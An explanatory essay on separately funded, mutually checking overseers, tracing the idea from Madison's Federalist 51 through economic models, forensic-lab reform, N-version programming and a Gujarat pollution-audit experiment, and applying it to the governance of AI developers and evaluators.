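# Separately funded overseers that check each other: the design, its record, and its use in AI governance

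## What it means for overseers to check each other's stated intent

Structural adversarialism arranges oversight so that several separately funded bodies have the power and the incentive to test one another's claims. An overseer is any body that examines how an organisation behaves, such as a regulator, an auditor, an outside evaluator, an accident investigator or a council of residents. Separate funding means that neither the organisation under examination nor another overseer's funder can withdraw an overseer's money. Overseers face the same suspicion as the organisation they watch, and nobody gets credit for good intentions. For example, a regulator checks a company, an outside evaluator checks both the company and the regulator's assessment of it, and neither loses its budget for reporting the other's mistakes.

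The arrangement responds to the difficulty of verifying stated intent, which is what an organisation or overseer says it aims to do. A company that builds AI systems, the agency that regulates it and the charity that campaigns against it may all say that they act for safety. Outsiders can see only their conduct, which often fits several motives. A company that calls for strict licensing may fear an accident or may want to keep smaller competitors out, and quite possibly its managers could not say how much each motive contributes.

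In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) applied the term "structurally power-seeking" to the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and advocates who worry that advanced AI could do great harm. He meant that the community tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, such as raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and keeping some research from release. He did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he thought that doing the right thing often requires some power. But he argued that outside observers have trouble knowing how far to trust stated motives, especially since sincere and self-interested people often bring about the same outcome. He added that the wider world tends to judge such actions by their effect on the balance of power, whatever reasons people give, and he thought this a useful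 habit because arguments so often justify a grab for power after the fact.

The same difficulty applies to Ngo's own post. He disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how much influence AI safety advocates have, and that the company had not reviewed the text. Readers can take the disclosure into account, but they cannot check his actual motives.

### Madison's answer

James Madison (1788) gave the classic reply to this problem in *The Federalist 51*, published that February in defense of the proposed constitution of the United States. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison asked what would keep the legislature, the executive and the courts from absorbing one another's powers. He thought limits imposed from outside had proved inadequate, so he proposed giving the people who run each branch the constitutional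 means to resist the others and personal motives for using them. Officials would tie their ambitions to the powers of their offices, so in defending their own standing they would also defend the division of powers. Rival interests would make up for "the defect of better motives", a policy Madison thought could be found throughout human affairs, private as well as public.

Madison thought a check needed both the power to act and a motive to use it. An inspectorate with every legal power to enter a factory will find little if its staff gain nothing by finding fault and risk their careers by it, and so will a campaigner who is eager to find fault but can't see the records. Madison also saw that the rivals may be badly matched. He expected the legislature to dominate any republican government, so he wanted to split it into two branches and strengthen the executive against it. For oversight generally,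 this means that setting a strong body against a weak one is not enough.

Overseers arranged in this way therefore test claims and conduct, and never certify motives. If a company says that it puts safety first, a rival cannot check that claim, but it can check a narrower one, such as that the company runs a given test before every release and holds back any model that fails. The rival can ask for the records, repeat the test, or find a model that was released despite failing. The rival's own motives do not matter either. If it exposes a skipped test out of spite, the finding still holds, provided that others can inspect the evidence.

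For the same reason, a clean record doesn't establish a company's good intent. A company watched by several hostile overseers may behave well only because they are watching, so its record doesn't show that the oversight could safely end.

Madison argued from human nature and offered no measurements. He called dependence on the people the primary control on a government and rivalry between departments an auxiliary precaution.

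### Five lines of independence

How freely an overseer can contradict another body depends on what that body can take away from it. There are five things to ask:

- Who pays? Enron, the American energy company, paid its outside auditor millions, the auditor signed the books, and both firms went under, a story from which *Who Can Say No?* (2026) draws the moral "Whoever pays the checker owns the checker."
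- Who appoints? A minister who chooses the head of a safety regulator can pass over every candidate likely to embarrass the ministry.
- Who grants access? AI developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, so an evaluator with ample money of its own may still see only what the developer chooses to show.
- Who controls publication? A company with a redaction right, meaning a contractual power to remove specified material from an overseer's published report, could let the favourable findings out and keep the others in.
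- Who can end the arrangement? Researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and some have called for a safe harbour to protect them.

A body that describes itself as independent may mean only one of these. Madison dealt with three of them and gave them different weight. He was strict about pay. If the executive or the judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, he wrote, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". He was more flexible about appointment. In principle, he thought, the people should choose the members of every department through separate channels, but judges need unusual qualifications, so he preferred whatever method would find qualified people. He accepted this exception because judges held their posts permanently, which would soon destroy any sense of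 obligation to whoever had appointed them. Independence in one respect can therefore sometimes make up for dependence in another. A regulator whom a minister can appoint but not dismiss is more independent than one whom the minister can both appoint and dismiss.

Access probably deserves a higher place on a list of what AI overseers need than it would have had on an eighteenth-century list. Congress can read a statute or a judgment without asking the courts for permission. An evaluator of an AI system often needs unreleased models, internal test results and conversations with staff, all of which the developer controls. An evaluator with an endowment and its own board can publish what it likes, but without access it will have little to report.

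### Redundancy, the neutral auditor and the devil's advocate

Three other arrangements look similar but work differently. One is redundancy, which means having more than one overseer do the same job, whether or not they have any motive to contradict each other. The two-key rule for nuclear weapons is a nearly pure case. *Who Can Say No?* describes two officers who must turn two keys at the same moment, with the keys too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule stops either officer from acting alone, but it gives neither a reason to look for faults in the other's judgement, and a false order that deceives one may well deceive both. Two inspectorates with the same funder, training and data are in much the same position. Engineers call this danger common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. Formal models of rivalry help to show when a second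 overseer adds anything.

A more serious alternative is for a government to choose one neutral expert body as its auditor, shield it from pressure and rely on its verdict. Madison considered the political version, a power above all the factions, such as a hereditary monarch. He thought it precarious protection at best, because that power might side with the oppressor as easily as with the victim.

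The political theorist Samuel Bagg (2021), in *Fighting Power with Power*, reached a similar conclusion about modern agencies, drawing on K. Sabeel Rahman's history of American regulation. In that history, reformers of the New Deal era tried to insulate expert administrators from politics. This kept politicians out but left agencies open to other influences. An agency that regulates an industry in detail often has to rely on the firms it regulates for information, and officials who share those firms' social background can come to share their outlook. Either can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, even without bribery or bad intentions.

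Bagg's alternative is what he calls "institutionalized oppositional expertise". Regulators would have to defend their decisions against adversaries whose mandate is to show where a decision serves a private interest at the public's expense. He listed several ways of doing this:

- placing contrarians inside agencies;
- reimbursing outsiders who bring a successful challenge;
- giving courts or watchdog agencies a power of review.

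Bagg would add juries of randomly selected citizens, who would hear the agency and its opponents and then approve the decision, reject it or send it elsewhere for review. He would also give extra support to the opponents of regulated industries, because those industries have strong reasons to influence the rules and the money and organisation to do it. Madison similarly thought the executive needed strengthening against the legislature. Bagg did not consider any of this a permanent solution, because he expected powerful interests to learn, in time, how to manipulate adversarial procedures as well.

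In AI policy, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related case against relying on one overseer. It argues that governments would struggle to audit the most advanced AI systems themselves, because the systems change quickly and auditors need rare skills and sustained access to company secrets. It therefore favours largely private auditors, with public authorities setting the rules and enforcing them as a backstop. It also claims that this arrangement would keep power over oversight from gathering in one institution and divide the work among bodies with different incentives, expertise and failure modes. But different incentives help only if the bodies examine some of the same claims. An auditor and a ministry that each handle a separate stage may never be able to check each other. Financial auditing, the model the paper cites, has also had serious failures, including that of Enron's auditor.

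The remaining practice that resembles mutual checking is assigned devil's advocacy, in which an organisation asks one of its own people to argue the other side. It costs little and keeps the argument inside the organisation. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether it has the same effects as real disagreement, and described the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article for the magazine Spirituality & Health.

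In the first study, begun in 1998, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each had to choose a level of compensation, and all favoured a low one. The messages they read from the others were preprogrammed. Some participants met no dissent, some met a member who seemed sincerely to favour high compensation, and some met a member who made the same arguments but whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held.

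In the second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups of four worked through a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, an accomplice of the experimenters, typed objections from a fixed script. In one condition she presented the dissenting view as her own. In the other three, the experimenters had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her script, or knew that she agreed with it. Afterwards the participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Only authentic dissent raised the number and quality of the solutions. The devil's advocate who was known to agree with her script did no better than the other two, although she differed from the authentic dissenter only in having been asked to play the role.

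*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result from outside Nemeth's laboratory. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and tested whether the groups sought out information favouring the choice they already preferred. Groups whose members really disagreed at the start resisted this bias better than groups that used the devil's advocate technique.

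It is unclear how much of this applies to institutions, because the experimenters measured how hearing an objection affected people's thinking. An overseer's finding can have an effect even if the company's managers learn nothing from it, as long as a judge, a customer or a reporter can read it. The officially mandated adversary in Bagg's proposal also holds an assigned role, so officials may discount its objections for the same reason that Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted the devil's advocate. The most likely remedy is to pick opponents who have something at stake, such as a union whose members work the machines or residents who breathe the air.

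Sincerity is not enough either. The Catholic Church kept an official devil's advocate in its procedure for making saints from 1587 until 1983. According to Nemeth's article, when the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. He was clearly sincere, but the Church had chosen him and also ruled on his arguments, which it found irrelevant.

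### Other names for the idea

Few people use the phrase "structural adversarialism". Most of the discussion uses the terms "checks and balances" or "separation of powers". In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper uses "checks and balances" when he argues that technical work on AI systems cannot replace institutions able to constrain the people who control those systems. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) combines "checks and balances" with "polycentric governance" (government by many centres of authority). It proposes checks among the people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems, which it treats as an actor in their own right.

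Bagg writes of "adversarialism" and "countervailing power". He also mentions "tripartism", which originally meant bargaining between employers, unions and the state. Scholars of regulation have borrowed the term for schemes that give a third party a formal role alongside the regulator and the firm. "Rivalrous redundancy" means having duplicate overseers who compete. Some legal scholars prefer the language of contest, as in *The Administrative Agon* (2022), a Yale Law Journal article whose title uses the Greek word for a struggle.

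The word "adversarial" can mislead here, because writing on AI audits often uses it to describe how an auditor gets access to the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies it to outside audits carried out without the developer's data, model parameters or documentation, and contrasts these with collaborative audits. Adversarial auditors in this sense need nobody's permission, but they can study only how the system behaves from outside. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff, sees far more but needs the company's permission. Either could be part of a structurally adversarial arrangement. An overseer may work with a company every day, on good terms, and still belong in one if it is secure enough to say in public that the company is wrong.

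## Why rival overseers can find more, and when they fail together

A second overseer costs money, so anyone arguing for rivalry has to show that two opposed overseers find more than one good investigator would on the same budget. Economists have made one argument about effort and another about bribery, and a proposal to reform American crime laboratories adds a third. In all three, the gain shrinks if the overseers tend to fail for the same reason, such as a shared funder.

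### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole modelled a decision-maker who cannot see how hard an investigator looks for evidence, so the investigator's pay can depend only on the decision that follows. For instance, the investigator might get a bonus if the inquiry leads to a change.

Suppose a regulator has to tighten the rules for a product, loosen them or leave them alone. An investigator can search for evidence in favour of tightening and for evidence in favour of loosening, and each search has a 30% chance of finding something. If the investigator finds evidence for only one change, the regulator makes that change. If the investigator finds evidence for both or neither, the regulator leaves the rules alone and the investigator gets no bonus.

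An investigator who searches one side earns the bonus 30% of the time. If she searches both, she earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search doubles her work but adds only 12 percentage points to her chance of a bonus, because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels what she already has. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing. She also has a reason to cheat, because when she finds evidence on both sides, she does better to hide one side's.

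Now the regulator hires two advocates instead. One earns a bonus only if the rules get tighter, the other only if they get looser. Each earns the bonus when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. An advocate who doesn't search never earns it, so searching raises his chance by 21 percentage points. If a search costs $1,000, the single investigator needs a bonus of about $8,330 before she will search both sides, and the regulator pays her $3,500 on average. Each advocate needs a bonus of only about $4,760, and the regulator pays the two of them a combined $2,000 on average.

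The advantage in this example would disappear if the regulator could pay a fixed sum for each piece of evidence, whichever side it supported. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, allows pay to depend on the information provided and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones, presumably because a partisan already wants the result. The example also assumes that people can hide evidence but can't forge it. It needs both advocates because one alone will bring only half the evidence.

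Koppl (2012), in *Leveraging Bias in Forensic Science*, drew on related work to argue that opposed experts also disclose more. Any fact relevant to a dispute helps one side or the other, so someone always has a reason to reveal it. The argument holds even if both experts are biased, as long as their interests are strongly opposed. This condition is hard to meet. For example, a company and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract don't have strongly opposed interests, and a damaging fact may help neither of them.

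### Why two regulators may be harder to bribe

The effort argument assumes that nobody pays the advocates to lose. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) considers regulators who would make a corrupt bargain if they would profit from it. It shows that dividing regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several such regulators can protect the public against capture.

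Their model is more elaborate, but a simple example illustrates the idea. A factory stands to gain $10 million by hiding a defect, so it can offer a single inspector up to $10 million for silence. A government that wants to keep him honest by rewarding him has to offer more than that. Suppose instead that two inspectors hold different records, either of which would reveal the defect, and that the government promises $6 million to whoever reports it first. The factory now has to pay each inspector more than $6 million, and the total of more than $12 million exceeds what it would gain by hiding the defect.

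Laffont and Martimort's result holds only if the regulators make "safe offers", meaning that they ask for bribes the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. A regulator who sees only part of the firm's affairs can't tell exactly how much his silence is worth to the firm, so to be safe he has to ask for a modest bribe, which the government can outbid more cheaply.

The way the government divides the records can make bribery cheaper. If the defect shows up only when someone compares both sets, the factory needs to bribe only one inspector. The inspectors' knowledge has to overlap enough for each to expose the problem alone. The inspectors also have to bargain separately. If one ministry or foundation pays them both, the factory can put all its pressure on the funder instead.

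### Rival crime laboratories

Koppl and Balko's *Forensic Science Needs Checks and Balances* (2008) applied the argument to American crime laboratories. They wrote that each laboratory has a monopoly on the evidence it receives, because once the police send evidence to one laboratory, another is unlikely ever to examine it. They proposed what Koppl calls "rivalrous redundancy", in which every jurisdiction would have several competing laboratories and some randomly chosen evidence would go to more than one of them. Examiners would know that a rival laboratory might be testing the same sample, but not whether one was.

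Rivalry matters because duplication alone can achieve very little. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI assigned three of its top fingerprint examiners to a print from a bag of detonators. The FBI declared a "100 percent match" to an American, Brandon Mayfield, and arrested him as a material witness. The Spanish National Police objected and matched the print to another man, and the FBI then withdrew its identification and released Mayfield. The three FBI examiners duplicated each other's work, but none of them had anything obvious to gain by contradicting the others. The Spanish police had their own examiners and their own investigation to get right. This is only one case, though, and nobody had designed the Spanish police as a check on the FBI.

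Koppl and Balko also described a sheriff's office in Seminole County, Florida, where a fingerprint examiner wrote a memo in 2007 accusing a colleague of incompetence. State investigators found that the colleague had made seven bad identifications and that the examiner had improperly verified some of the colleague's work. The examiner lost her fingerprint duties. Her complaint seems to have been correct, but someone in her position who thought only of her career would have kept quiet. A rival laboratory would not have had that reason to keep quiet, because it would have had no part in the original errors.

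Duplicate testing costs far less than a wrongful conviction. Using figures for 2002, Koppl and Balko estimated that two extra fingerprint examinations cost $100 and that imprisoning a wrongly convicted person costs about $100,000. On those numbers, the extra examinations pay for themselves if false matches occur in more than about 0.1% of cases, and Koppl and Balko thought the true rate was at least 0.8%. They assumed that the extra examinations would remove almost all false matches, which is optimistic if examiners in different laboratories share the same training and habits. But on their estimates, the examinations would still break even if they removed only about one false match in seven.

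### What a shared funder does to the arithmetic

To see how much a common weakness matters, suppose three overseers examine the same product and each misses a given fault 40% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

Suppose instead that one funder pays all three overseers, and that 20% of the time something about this funder makes all three miss the fault. It may have told them that the subject is off limits, or chosen three teams who all think this kind of fault can't happen. The rest of the time, the overseers work independently and each misses the fault 25% of the time. Each overseer still misses the fault 40% of the time overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), as before. But the chance that all three miss it is now 21.25% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³), more than three times the earlier figure.

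The general formula for the chance that everyone misses the fault is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ

where c is the chance that the common cause silences everybody, m is the chance that an overseer misses the fault when it doesn't, and n is the number of overseers. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. So c is a floor, and no number of additional overseers with the same funder can bring the failure rate below it.

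| Overseers | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| One | 40% |
| Three who fail independently | 6.4% |
| Three with a shared funder | 21.25% |
| Four with the same shared funder | 20.3% |
| Three with a shared funder, plus one separately funded overseer who catches only 30% of faults | 14.9% |

The last two rows compare two ways of spending money on a fourth overseer. One who is as good as the others but has the same funder lowers the chance that every overseer misses a fault by about one percentage point, from 21.25%. One who misses 70% of faults, but for reasons unrelated to the others' failures, lowers it to about 14.9%. In this example, any separately funded overseer who catches more than about 4.4% of faults is a better use of the money than a competent fourth overseer with the same funder. This assumes that the newcomer's failures are unrelated to the others', which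 separate funding makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

Each overseer misses 40% of faults with or without the shared funder, so an outsider who studied their individual records would probably assume that all three together miss 6.4%. Estimating c requires knowing how often all three missed the same fault, and usually nobody learns of those faults until something goes wrong.

More overseers also raise more false alarms. If three independent overseers each wrongly object to 10% of sound products, at least one of them will object to 27.1% of sound products. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 products are faulty. One overseer catches 30 of the faulty products and wrongly objects to 95 of the sound ones. Three together catch about 47 and raise about 257 false alarms. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut the false alarms to about 27, but it would also cut the faults caught to about 32, barely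 more than one overseer catches alone.

A sensible response is to treat one overseer's alarm as a reason to look again, and to require stronger evidence before anyone blocks the product. Rivals can also help here, since an overseer that gains by contradicting another has a reason to test the other's alarms. Mayfield was released because this kind of correction exposed the FBI's false match.

### How one funder can make several overseers fail

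At least five things can raise c without a funder ordering anyone to keep quiet, and some of them require no bad intentions.

- The funder selects like-minded people. Koppl imagined a national institute that paid for most forensic research, and compared two panels of reviewers for its grants. One consisted of scientists who think it meaningless to speak of an error rate for a whole field, the other of scientists who disagree. Both panels would try to uphold the highest standards, and they would still fund very different research, with the second far more likely to pay for studies of error rates.
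- Grantees censor themselves. A researcher who expects to apply again next year may drop a finding that would embarrass the funder or its friends, and the funder may never learn that the finding existed.
- Everyone uses the same methods. Funders like results that they can compare, so they may ask every grantee to run the same tests. If the tests can't detect a certain fault, none of the grantees will find it.
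- Grantees are reluctant to criticise one another. They meet at the same events, review one another's proposals and may hope to work together, and a public attack on a fellow grantee can look like disloyalty to the funder. This weakens the checks between overseers even if each of them remains quite willing to criticise the company.
- The money can stop for all of them at once. A foundation may lose its wealth, change its priorities or give way to political pressure, and every overseer that depends on it then has to cut staff in the same year.

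A contract that guarantees editorial freedom prevents some self-censorship, but it doesn't affect whom the funder selects or whether overseers use the same methods. A long grant or an endowment protects against a sudden loss of money, but the funder will still have chosen the people. For most of these problems, the surest remedy is at least one overseer with a different source of funding.

### Separate teams can make the same mistake

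Separate funding would not reduce c to zero, because people who have never met can make the same mistake. The best-known evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, which engineers proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run together, and the majority's output counts as correct. If the versions fail independently, several are very unlikely to fail on the same input.

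John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment, which ran it on a million more. The researchers checked each answer against the output of another program that had already been through several million tests.

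Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 tests with multiple failures would have been expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

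In one pair from their tables, the version written in Virginia failed 323 times, and the version written in California failed every one of those times too. The California version failed on only 936 of a million tests, so if the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed together.

The mistakes were subtle. Several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer left out the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion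 Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They also thought unusual mistakes may be easier to catch in testing, which would leave the common ones. Either could happen in oversight. If a company's own testers find the easy faults before any outsider arrives, the remaining faults will be the ones most people miss.

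The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli raised a harder problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which is that no feasible experiment can show that versions fail independently when the system is supposed to fail extremely rarely. The same limit applies to anyone who relies on several overseers to prevent a rare disaster.

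According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again producing many versions from one specification. Versions written by a single model could easily have more in common than the students' programs did, and the same goes for several AI overseers built on one model.

The experiment tested separation without rivalry, because nobody in it had a motive to find fault with anyone else's program. Rivals might have caught some of the shared errors, but a rival who misunderstood the geometry in the same way would have missed them too, however motivated. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways all the components could fail together and then changing the design. The equivalent in oversight would be to choose overseers who work differently,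 for example one who tests the product, one who reads the company's internal records and one who talks to the staff.

### Overseers who relax because others are watching

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that additional safeguards can make a system less safe. He was writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. He gave three reasons. One bad guard can defeat all the others, for instance by helping the attackers. Each guard may make less effort because he expects the others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take more risks.

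Shirking is the most serious of these for rival overseers. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrated it with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman suspected that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, but he offered no evidence that fewer would have caught it.

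Extra overseers do harm only if the effect is strong. In the earlier example of three independent overseers, each would have to become lazy enough to miss about 74% of faults before the three together did worse than one diligent overseer who misses 40%. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made a similar point about Sagan's model. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with six guards. When Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the collapse disappeared. With a 5% reduction, the force became almost perfectly effective and stayed that way as it grew.

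Bunn added that people can be braver in larger groups. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if there were more of them. Similarly, an evaluator may be more willing to contradict a powerful company if there are other evaluators.

Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how strong these effects are, and Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation from Sagan's ideas. In the simulation, infiltration by insiders made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the damage worse. Overconfidence alone did not make security fall as the force grew. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is internally consistent, but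 it can't show how real guards behave.

The best reply to Sagan is that rivalry weakens an overseer's incentive to relax. If 100 reviewers sign the same form, no single reviewer gets the blame for a missed fault. But if an overseer declares a product safe and a competitor then finds a fault, the overseer will look foolish and the competitor will gain. Koppl and Balko's random duplicate tests rely on this, since an examiner never knows which of her results a rival will check. However, overseers who compete for attention may all chase the faults that are quickest to find or easiest to publicise. Rivalry also doesn't stop a company from taking greater risks because it believes that somebody will catch its mistakes.

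### Contests that favour the stronger side

The communication scholar Michael Karlberg objects to adversarial arrangements more generally. In his doctoral dissertation, *The codes of adversarialism*, he examined contests in the economy, politics, law, the mass media, social advocacy and universities, and argued that in each, adversarial structures "appear to privilege more powerful social groups". The side with more money can hire better experts and keep going longer. It may also benefit from the common belief that whoever wins a fair fight deserved to win.

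Contests between rivals can be lopsided, as in criminal justice. Koppl counted about 1.5 million police, prison and probation officers in the United States in 2008, and doubted that any group on the defendants' side could compete with them for long over control of a national forensic institute. A prosecutor can usually call on a crime laboratory, but a poor defendant may have nobody who can read its report critically.

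Koppl's answer was to pay for the weaker side. He wanted defendants to have a right to forensic expertise, and he and Balko proposed giving poor defendants vouchers to hire an expert of their choice, so that experts would have to compete for clients. He also thought this reform would be hard to abolish because the defence experts would have jobs and standing to protect, whereas a new rule or oversight board has no such defenders once the affected parties learn how to get round it. Bagg's extra support for the opponents of regulated industries follows the same reasoning, as does tripartism, which an Alaskan oil port has tried with an industry-funded citizens' council.

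Separate funding answers the part of Karlberg's objection that concerns money, provided that the stronger side can't take the money back. The weaker side also needs access to the evidence, because even a well-paid expert can do little without it. Funding doesn't answer Karlberg's deeper complaint that a culture of contest crowds out cooperative ways of solving problems. People may stop reporting their own mistakes if an opponent can use the reports against them. Aviation has tried to reduce this danger with confidential reporting.

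## Factory pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays

The case for separate funding has so far rested on theory and a few well-known failures. Four economists tested it in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of several hundred factories, kept the existing arrangement at the rest, and compared the auditors' reports with the factories' actual air and water pollution.

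### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the High Court responded by ordering polluting factories to have outside audits, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. (The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, or 3ie, helped fund the later experiment.) Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

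*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the audits worked. An audit team visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. Under safeguards added by the court, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification if they filed a false report.

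But the auditors still depended on the plants for their income. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the average price was about 24,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost the auditor about 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Several with good reputations had cut back on audits because they couldn't produce accurate ones at a profit, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to 3ie.

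The Board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The Board's review of them was mostly a formality, and industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the Board never followed up on them.

### Four changes at 233 factories

The researchers worked with the Board in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They started with 633 plants that seemed to need an audit and randomly put half of those in each region under new rules. They then applied the same criteria to both groups to remove plants that turned out not to need one. This left 233 plants under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010, and the new rules had four parts:

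- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment. A pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
- Re-measurement. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced after a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
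- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

With a 20% chance of re-measurement per visit, an auditor who made 30 visits a year would expect six of them to be re-measured. If the draws were independent, the chance that none were re-measured would be about one in 800.

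Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took pollution readings at a sample of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know this might happen. These readings let the researchers compare reported with measured pollution under both sets of rules.

### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good.

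| | Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Colleges' readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming to comply as cheaply as possible.

Across all pollutants, the colleges' readings at plants under the old rules were within the limit 56% of the time, and the auditors' readings were within it 29 percentage points more often. The new rules reduced this excess by 23 points, or about 81% (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 31 points), so some false reporting remained. Under either set of rules, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this, the reduction was 19 points.

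The result held within individual audit firms, so it isn't explained by better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules. Firms that had been covering for their clients were able to report high pollution once the clients had no say in hiring or paying them.

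Reputation had not been enough to keep auditors honest under the old rules. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 17 audit firms that plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen of the firms reported less pollution, on average, than the colleges measured, and for seven the difference was statistically significant. The more accurate firms seemed to charge more, although the sample was too small to be sure, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers argued that clean plants hired honest auditors to prove to the Board that they were clean. This gave honest auditors some business, but dirty plants could still hire auditors willing to underreport their pollution.

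### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants, leaving out those that were also receiving extra inspections in a parallel experiment. Plants under the new rules polluted less than the comparison group by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction dropped to 0.11. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in emissions.

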